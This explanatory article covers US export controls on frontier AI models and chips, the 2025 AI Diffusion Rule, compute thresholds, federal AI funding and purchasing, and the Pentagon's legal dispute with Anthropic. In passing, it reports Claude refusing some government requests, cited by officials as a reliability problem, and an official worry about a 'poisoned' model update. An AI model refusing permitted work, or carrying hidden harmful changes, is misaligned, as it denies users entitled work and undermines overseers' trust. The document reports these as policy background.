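# Export controls on advanced AI and the role of government in setting standards for frontier models

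## Who holds frontier models and what export control law covers

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or technical information leave a country or pass to certain people. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to dual-use goods, such as lasers, sensors and aircraft electronics, which have both civilian and military uses. The United States has also applied them to the most advanced AI chips since October 2022, and it extended them to AI models in 2025 and 2026. Over the same two years, governments have tried to set standards for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Private companies build these models and run them on machines they own or rent, so a government that wants to restrict or test one has to work through its developer.

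Three American companies hold the strongest models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a 17 November ranking by an independent testing firm, places Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The developers also hold stronger, unreleased models, and outsiders know little about them beyond what the developers disclose. Officials sometimes learn about new models before the public does. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, one developer showed the US government what its next models could do before launching them in June 2026. At the government's request, it then opened them first to a small group of "trusted partners", organisations that may use a restricted model before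 its general release.

All four models in that ranking are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the best of these models come from China. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) noted in February that every open model under serious discussion over the past year was Chinese, whereas Meta's Llama models had once held that position. How far open models trail closed ones depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag in the first months of 2026 at four months. In late October Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a gap of 12 points (58 against 46) on a rebuilt version of its index, up from 3. Some of that jump probably comes from the rebuilding, since 60% of the new index rests on private test sets or held-out answers, which are harder to train for. The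 developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top open-weight model in that table, had not yet published its weights.

### Chips, weights, hosted access and know-how

A government that wants to decide who benefits from a frontier model can act on the chips, the weights, hosted access or the know-how.

Chips are physical objects that pass through customs, but people can use them remotely. A company in Shanghai can rent computing power in Kuala Lumpur and train its own model there without any chip entering China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) targets that practice. It is a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls on civilian and dual-use items. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older rules use "AI", because an executive order of September 2026 changed the term for federal agencies. The new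 term does not imply any level of capability.

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, make up a one-terabyte file that fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the original developer cannot monitor this or revoke the copy.

Hosted access means using the model over the internet, through an app or an API (a connection for other software), while the weights stay on the provider's machines. The provider can keep records, refuse certain requests, close an account or switch the model off for everyone. This makes hosted access far easier to withdraw than weights. But hosted users can still use the model's capabilities. For example, a user can get a model to find a flaw in a bank's software without having the weights.

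Know-how covers training methods, source code and the judgement of experienced staff. It spreads when people change jobs, talk or publish, and border checks don't detect it.

### From item to licence

Several US statutes restrict exports, as Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) sets out, and the State Department handles weapons under one of them. For civilian and dual-use items the statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS carries it out through a body of rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter works through them in roughly the order that BIS (2020) gives in its own guidance:

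1. Is the item "subject to the EAR"? An item, in BIS's *Determine what is subject to the EAR*, is a commodity, software or technology. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* takes in everything located in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is. It also takes in foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled US content (10% by value for a few embargoed countries, usually 25% for the rest) and certain goods that foreign factories make with specified US technology. Software and information that someone has published without restriction fall outside.
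2. What is its classification? The Commerce Control List gives each listed item an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. An unlisted item that is still subject to the EAR gets the label EAR99 and usually travels freely.
3. Where is it going? The exporter checks the ECCN against a chart of countries.
4. Who will receive it? Some companies and people may receive little or nothing without a licence, whatever the item.
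5. What will they do with it? An end-use control requires a licence because of the purpose, even where the classification and the country would not.

If any of the last three answers triggers a requirement, the exporter needs a licence from BIS unless an exception applies. Officials may review the application case by case or start with a presumption of denial.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the November 2026 rule, a shipment of AI chips with the ECCN 3A090 to a Malaysian company needs a licence because of the destination. A shipment to a Norwegian company does not, unless the exporter knows that the Norwegian data centre will supply a large volume of computing to a company headquartered in China. In that case, the end use makes a licence necessary.

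Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if nothing leaves the country. Showing the person the material or discussing it with them can count as a release. A US laboratory could therefore need a licence before one of its foreign engineers reads a controlled document. The definition excludes object code, the machine-readable form in which programs run.

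The rules described so far are published and apply to every exporter. BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that specified exports now need a licence. One of the provisions that allow this, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, covers any item subject to the regulations, even one not previously controlled, where BIS finds an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in China, Russia and certain other countries. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that chip companies received such letters in 2022, before the public rule of 7 October that year. The argument for these letters is that officials can act on a danger within days, while a rule takes months to draft. In the same article, a lawyer complained that the items in these letters appear on no control list and do not get equal treatment. Competitors may not know that a restriction exists or whether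 it should apply to them too.

### Weights and hosted access in export law

Sending a file of weights abroad fits the ordinary definition of an export, a "shipment or transmission out of the United States", but the law has lacked a settled classification for weights. BIS created one, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025, but never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. The control list now has no entry specifically for model weights. If weights count as software or technology, the end-use controls and is-informed letters can still apply to them.

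Under BIS's definitions, a company that sends unclassified software or technology abroad with sufficiently strong end-to-end encryption has not exported it, provided that the company does not deliberately store the file in a country under a US arms embargo. But if the company hands over the means of decryption, knowing that this will release the contents without a required licence, it needs the same authorisation as for the contents themselves.

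Hosted access fits the definitions much less well because the user receives neither the weights nor the source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, Mayer Brown points out, and BIS still has them on its website. Commerce took the opposite position in June 2026, when it treated API access as a release in an is-informed letter to Anthropic. The letter was Commerce's first order against a deployed model.

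The newer position has a serious argument behind it. A foreign intelligence service that wants working attack code can get it from the model's answers, so a rule that restricts access to the model file but not to the answers doesn't address the danger. The older view looks stronger on the wording of the regulations. Mayer Brown adds that a bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that BIS does not have that power yet. The inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

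### Estimating training compute

Anyone who writes a rule for frontier models has to say which models it covers. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so a common substitute is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that the model processes in training. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those only the active parameters count.

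Take a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP

Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, if each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Control over chips therefore also gives some control over who can train such a model.

The example is almost exactly at a threshold that BIS has used. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, and the law firm King & Spalding explained that closed models below 10^26 operations and all open-weight models fell outside the control. Such a threshold is simple to state, and a developer can calculate before training whether a model will cross it, but it is a rough guide to danger. The formula leaves out failed runs, much of the later training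 by trial and error, and the computing a model uses while it answers. Better methods also let later models do more with less computing. For a closed model, outsiders often have to guess both of the formula's inputs.

### Standards, commitments, licences and duties

The EAR define a standard as a document that provides, "for common and repeated use", rules, guidelines or characteristics for products and related processes. They include this definition because BIS exempts some standards work from control. Following a standard is optional unless a law or contract requires it.

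Suppose a government wants developers to test each new frontier model for its ability to break into computer networks. A standard would describe how to run the test without requiring anyone to run it. A voluntary commitment would be a developer's promise to run the test or let officials run it. The developer could later withdraw, but would lose some reputation and goodwill. A licence requirement would bar the developer from releasing the model until an official agreed. A binding duty would require the developer to run the test or face a penalty, but it would not need permission to release the model.

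Licences and duties both have the force of law, but they have different effects when the government does nothing. A developer that needs a licence cannot release its model until an official approves the application, while a developer under a duty can go ahead even if no official checks that it has complied. Supporters of licensing want the check to come before any harm. Opponents fear that a slow or unfriendly agency could keep a product off the market without ever having to justify a refusal.

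The main US instrument for frontier models is formally voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine certain models before other trusted partners receive them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as more oversight that stops short of formal licensing. Early access may help agencies find dangerous capabilities before a model's public release, but the arrangement has gaps if a major developer declines to take part. Developers may not be entirely free to decline, because a company that knows Commerce can impose a licence requirement by letter has a strong reason to volunteer. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic ten days after the order, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies'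 compliance.

Congress could replace the promise with a legal requirement, and one pending bill would require certain models to be tested before release. But because the government neither built nor holds the model, officials would still depend on the developer to give them access to it, to provide figures on its training and, before release, often to tell them that it exists.

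## The US government as funder and customer of private laboratories

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies' share of the combined performance of the world's AI supercomputers rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest belonged to projects with mixed ownership or substantial state funding. The true shift may be larger, because companies publish less about their machines than public owners do.

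A public agency can still rent computing power from a cloud company, so these figures measure ownership rather than access. But the agency has to accept the company's prices and terms, and private companies also own the strongest models. The US government has responded mainly by paying for research that uses AI and buying access to the models. It also promotes exports of American AI through a separate programme.

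### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories, is responsible for much of the work. In *The Genesis Mission Platform*, the department describes a single system, the American Science and Security Platform, that links supercomputers, experimental facilities and scientific data. In materials research, for example, a model could propose a new alloy and a robotic laboratory could make and measure a sample. The model would then use the measurements to propose another alloy.

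The order gave the department 90 days to assess what industry partners could supply and 120 days to choose a first set of data and models, according to GovWin's *Genesis Mission Launched to Address Scientific Challenges*, a briefing for government contractors. The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* adds that the department had 240 days to review robotic laboratories and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to show the platform working on at least one scientific challenge. The OECD notes that the order also told the department to write standard frameworks for partnerships with companies.

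Most of the funding became public in July 2026, when the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) put federal commitments at more than $5 billion, with contributions from over 15 agencies. The Energy Department selected 278 projects. The announcement does not break down the total by agency or year, so it is hard to tell how much is new.

The 18 research challenges in the announcement show what the government can offer that companies can't easily get elsewhere. The Department of Veterans Affairs plans to use health records and genetic data from its Million Veteran Program, along with the Energy Department's supercomputers, to train models that detect disease earlier. NASA has more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and satellites. The agency that maintains nuclear weapons has decades of test results that no company could collect.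 In several of these projects, agencies intend to train their own specialised models.

The mission depends on companies for much of the rest. GovWin lists cloud supercomputing, storage, networks and AI software among the things industry could supply. MoneyOval's *Trump's Genesis Mission Seeks AI Edge in Security and Science*, an article on a minor news site, names Nvidia, AMD, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise as hardware contributors. One project in the July announcement pairs "frontier AI" with chip-manufacturing data, but the government has no frontier model of its own. In return, the Energy Department plans to open parts of the platform to qualified firms as well as researchers.

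On its page marking the mission's first anniversary, the Department of Energy reports new capabilities and partnerships only in general terms. It presents no demonstration or scientific result, and says that the mission "is building" the platform. Projects chosen in July could hardly have produced much by the anniversary, but the platform had an August deadline. The clearest achievements so far are the funding and the choice of projects.

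### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, three days after Executive Order 14409. It directs the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run national security systems to adopt frontier models quickly. They had until 3 October to revise their purchasing so that they could get the newest models from several vendors and close the gap between what the public can use and what their own staff can use. The memorandum also orders a plan for secure computing facilities and a test range for AI.

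Laboratories that cooperate with the government can expect help with security. Agencies may share intelligence about threats, help to vet staff and run joint exercises that attack models to find their weaknesses. The help also covers defending against malicious distillation, in which an outsider trains a copycat model on a stronger model's answers.

The most important condition for suppliers requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It would be hard to meet this condition with a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer could always switch it off. A copy on government machines comes closer, but it may still refuse some requests because of its training. The memorandum leaves open whether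 such a refusal would mean that a company can block the system.

Agency heads must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" at odds with these policies. The rule also covers subcontractors, though agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the policies are likely to become contract requirements. The memorandum also orders a revision of the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, which the note says could radically change the American approach.

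The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and requires agencies to respect civil liberties. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC calls this language "lip service". Either way, existing law is the limit, and a supplier that wanted a stricter limit had already come into conflict with the Pentagon.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

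*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, describes how the military came to use Claude widely before the dispute began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

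In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to drop them. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

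Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. Lawfare, a legal publication, reported only one known earlier use of these powers, in September 2025.

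The Pentagon's best argument is about reliability. Before an operation, a commander has to know that the software will do what the law and the contract allow, and Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Officials cited requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Claude had refused. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits, and that an Anthropic executive had later questioned Claude's role in a military operation. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's terms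 of service.

Anthropic said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law predates what AI can do with data about Americans. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also had unrebutted evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control came from the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

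If a deployed model cannot change, the danger has to come from the next version. By the summer the government was making this argument, warning that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. The Pentagon and its cloud providers reduce the risk by testing each new model before approving it, but no set of tests covers every situation that might arise in a war.

The two laws gave Anthropic two separate cases, with different wording for the courts to apply:

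| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest term for the harm | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude a supplier from its national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts for work done for the department |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
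| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Michael wrote in his memorandum justifying the designation that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" through the press. A day after the designation, he wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had also threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. Lin found no legal basis for the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. She rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his authority, and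 left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took a different view of the other designation, which it had declined to suspend in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply during an active conflict. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had ample grounds to see a risk. Anthropic admitted to building restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped government users more than once. The majority rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted on the company's refusal of an essential contract term, not on its support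 for AI regulation.

Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took the word to mean skilful arrangement or control, which requires no bad motive. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as a defence against "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon found unreasonable.

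The wording gives each side some support. Congress wrote "any person" in § 4713, where the earlier law has "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and a restriction that a company states openly in its contract has little in common with sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggested a different meaning. Henderson's reading seems better, though the definition is loosely written and the majority's reading is possible.

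The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, because Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, both of which went far beyond a refusal to buy. But the courts plainly disagree about Hegseth's motive for the 3 March designations.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling protects the company's business with other agencies and its contractors'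 dealings outside defence work.

### What funding and purchasing can obtain

A large customer can negotiate favorable terms with a laboratory. The Pentagon obtained models made for its own use, looser terms than commercial users have, and the right to test each version before deployment. It could also turn to competitors. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. A government that can choose among several suppliers of similar quality will probably get most of the terms it wants from at least one of them.

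As a customer, the government has much less power over a company that is willing to lose the contract. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Most of the financial threat therefore came from pressure on other customers, especially the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, rather than from the loss of the Pentagon's own spending. Lin struck down that ban, and the D.C. Circuit's decision concerned only the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

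Excluding a supplier also hurts the government as a buyer. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began to deploy Mythos, a new Anthropic model, in April. She saw this as evidence that officials did not really fear the company. It also suggests that agencies find it hard to do without a leading model when only a few companies make one.

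Through Genesis, the government can also use research funding to direct scientists towards work on childhood cancer or the power grid, where the commercial reward may be small, and it can decide who works with its data. But the July announcement sets no conditions on how companies train or release their general-purpose models. Even a strict contract applies only to what the government buys, and the developer can offer the same model to other customers on different terms. To restrict those sales, the government needs a power it holds even when it is not a customer, such as the export law that Commerce used against Anthropic in June.

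## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and its control on model weights

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It put model weights on the US export control list for the first time and extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world. Companies had until 15 May to comply, and until January 2026 to meet some of the security requirements. The Trump administration announced in May that it would drop the rule, but it is still the only US export rule that has defined which model weights need a licence.

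### Country tiers and chip caps

The rule divided the world into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The bottom tier was China, Russia and other places under a US arms embargo. The law firm Steptoe counts 25 such places in its note *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. BIS kept its presumption of denial for this tier. All other countries were in the middle tier and faced new caps.

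BIS measured the caps in total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's arithmetic speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Each middle-tier country could receive 790 million units by the end of 2027, roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A country's cap could double if its government gave the US government security assurances. Orders totalling up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year needed no licence.

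A data centre company that passed a security review could go well beyond the national cap, to about 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027. BIS set these company limits about a year behind the cluster size it expected frontier training to need. Cloud companies from the top tier could get a single approval to build in most of the world, but had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

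### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The new classification, 4E091, applied to the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS chose that threshold because weights below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so a control on them would not have worked. It said it would consider better measures than training compute if they appeared.

Developers had to count the operations used in a model's initial training and in any later training, but not those used to collect data. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If that other model's weights were unpublished too, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Without this requirement, a company could have trained a large model, used its output to train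 a smaller one and exported the smaller one freely.

BIS left open-weight models out of the control because it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The control also did not cover closed models that companies made by training open ones further, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit.

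There was also an exclusion for closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would go to the trouble of diverting a closed model if a better one was free to download. To apply this, officials would estimate how many operations it would take to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published training methods. Call that number T. A closed model was then under control only if:

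counted operations ≥ 10^26 and counted operations ≥ T

T would rise as open models improved. To give developers some certainty, BIS specified that better training methods should not lower it. A developer could ask BIS for a ruling on how to classify its model, or classify the model itself using BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. The limit on extra training for an open model was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of T, whichever was higher.

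BIS wanted the exclusion to compare models' capabilities, but it did so imperfectly because T is a number of operations. BIS itself noted that closed developers have private techniques that get more capability out of the same compute. A developer using these techniques could build a model stronger than any open one with fewer than T operations, and its weights would not be controlled. The exclusion could also fail to cover a model weaker than the best open one, if an inefficient developer used more than T operations to train it, and the developer would still need a licence.

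### Who could hold the weights, and where

Sending 4E091 weights abroad required a licence for every destination, but a broad exception let companies headquartered in the top tier receive them anywhere outside the bottom tier if they stored them in a secure facility. BIS would review licence applications for companies headquartered elsewhere under a presumption of denial. An office was classified by the location of its company's headquarters, so the Paris office of a Brazilian bank counted as Brazilian.

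The security conditions required an accredited assessor to certify the data centre every year against a strict federal standard for cloud services. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a constant guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The weights had to be stored on machines that held no other organisation's data. The operator had to vet staff and refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a bottom-tier country.

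The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the whole file in six months or less, it had to be a narrow, well-defined API. For a one-terabyte file, the threshold was about 63 kilobytes a second, much slower than home broadband. A commercial service with many users would easily exceed it.

These were conditions for using the exception, so they did not apply to a developer that kept its weights in the United States and exported nothing. The rule also relaxed the usual treatment of foreign staff by letting permanent employees of top-tier companies work with the weights without a deemed export licence, even if they were Chinese citizens.

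BIS tried to close two other routes. It claimed jurisdiction over weights that a foreign company had trained abroad, if the company used advanced chips subject to US export rules. It also added a "red flag" for cloud providers, a warning sign that should prompt an exporter to ask questions. Suppose the US subsidiary of a Brazilian company rents chips in Virginia and trains a 4E091 model. No export has taken place, but the subsidiary could send the weights to its parent in seconds. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, and then either apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. If the customer exported the weights without a licence, the provider might be liable for aiding the violation.

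BIS placed no new restriction on hosted access. A Brazilian bank could use an American model through an API even though it had little chance of getting the weights.

### Three invented models

Suppose that three American developers each want to send the weights of a closed model to that bank.

| Model | How the developer made it | Operations that count | Licence needed in January 2025? | Licence needed if T rises to 2 × 10^26? |
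|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 trillion active parameters, 50 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Birch | 6 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on text from an unpublished older model | 1.31 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Cedar | An open model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, plus 2 × 10^25 more | 1 × 10^26 | No | No |

Alder is the simplest case. The standard formula puts its training compute at 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. The developer would need a licence and would probably not get one. It could still keep a copy in São Paulo without a licence, in a data centre run by an American company that met the security conditions.

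Birch also needs a licence, although the 6 × 10^25 operations used to train it would not require one by themselves. Its developer also used 7 × 10^25 operations to train the older model and 10^24 to generate the text, and counting these brings Birch's total to 1.31 × 10^26.

Cedar's training totals 10^26 operations, but it needs no licence under 4E091 because its developer started from an open model and added less than 2.5 × 10^25 operations. If the developer had added 4 × 10^25 operations instead, Cedar would have needed a licence.

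Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes a model that would take 2 × 10^26 operations to match. Birch falls below the new value of T, so its developer can send it to the bank without a licence. Cedar's allowance for extra training doubles to 5 × 10^25. A foreign company has loosened an American export control by publishing a model. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid guarding what is already available, but it makes the control's reach depend partly on what Chinese developers release. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimated for early 2026, 4E091 might have covered some closed models for only a few months after their release. A model trained with far more operations than the most efficient published methods required would have stayed controlled for longer.

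### The case for the rule and the objections to it

The best argument for controlling weights is that a leak cannot be undone. BIS gave the example of a terrorist group, which could keep the model's full capabilities indefinitely once it had the file. A model's design is harder to protect because developers often publish it, or outsiders can work it out. Anyone without the weights would need thousands of advanced chips to train their own model, and the chip caps were meant to make those chips hard to get. BIS also wanted each new generation of models to spread in stages, so that researchers could find its dangers and develop defences before copies were widespread.

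To justify the chip controls, BIS pointed to reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without controls. A worldwide licence requirement would let officials see who was buying large quantities and where the chips went. Steptoe notes that some AI companies publicly supported the rule, but doesn't name them.

Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia opposed the rule from the start. The company had an obvious commercial reason to object, since the rule limited sales to most of the world's countries, including many that posed no particular threat. In April 2025, seven Republican senators urged Commerce to withdraw the rule. They argued that it would push buyers towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes or encourage them to develop their own technology, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion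 Rule* by the law firm Jenner & Block.

Foreign governments also had reasons to object. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland, Portugal, Austria and 14 others fell under the caps, although they share a single market with Germany and France. According to the law firm O'Melveny, BIS cited concerns about American diplomacy in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia when it announced the withdrawal.

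These objections are mostly about chips. The control on weights would have cost companies much less, because developers already guarded their best closed models and could go on selling access to them online. Its benefits would also have been limited, because thieves would not apply for licences and the security conditions covered only copies abroad. The control would mainly have stopped developers from selling their weights to middle-tier governments or companies, and raised the standard of protection for copies in foreign data centres. Both effects seem worthwhile, and BIS could have kept them without the caps that caused most of the opposition.

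### Non-enforcement and the GAO decision

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement. Kirkland & Ellis (2025), a law firm, told clients that the earlier rules remained in effect because BIS was rescinding the new one. BIS did apply the earlier rules in practice, but Commerce had not yet legally repealed the new rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months.

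Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the press release. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can vote to reject it. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May, GAO considered whether an announcement of non-enforcement was such a rule.

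Commerce argued that the press release was only the first step in a longer process, and that agencies have discretion over what they enforce. GAO accepted the first argument for the planned repeal, which Commerce had not carried out. But it rejected that argument for the order to staff, which was final and would apply to every company in the future. Commerce had not issued a draft or asked for comments, which might have made the order provisional.

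The argument about discretion was harder to answer, because agencies often choose which violations to pursue. GAO compared the policy with the Education Department's year of leniency for student borrowers. Those borrowers still owed their payments and interest kept accruing, so the department had changed only the timing of penalties. Commerce, by contrast, had set aside the rule's licence requirements altogether. It had also told GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it difficult to present the policy as an internal matter. GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, that Commerce should have sent it to Congress, and that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

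The reasoning is persuasive, especially since Commerce had acknowledged that the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations. The practical effect was small because GAO could not make BIS enforce the rule. Congress could have rejected the policy, but only with President Trump's signature or by overriding his veto.

The decision created a legal risk for companies. A developer that sent Alder's weights to the Brazilian bank in the summer of 2025 would have broken a rule that was still legally in force, even though the government had said it would not enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, so a later administration might decide to enforce the rule. The developer could argue that it had relied on the press release. Pillsbury also pointed to General Prohibition 10, a provision of the EAR that bars people from dealing in items they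 know were exported illegally. That provision could have extended the risk to shippers, customers and service providers. The firm advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule.

### Rescission and what remains

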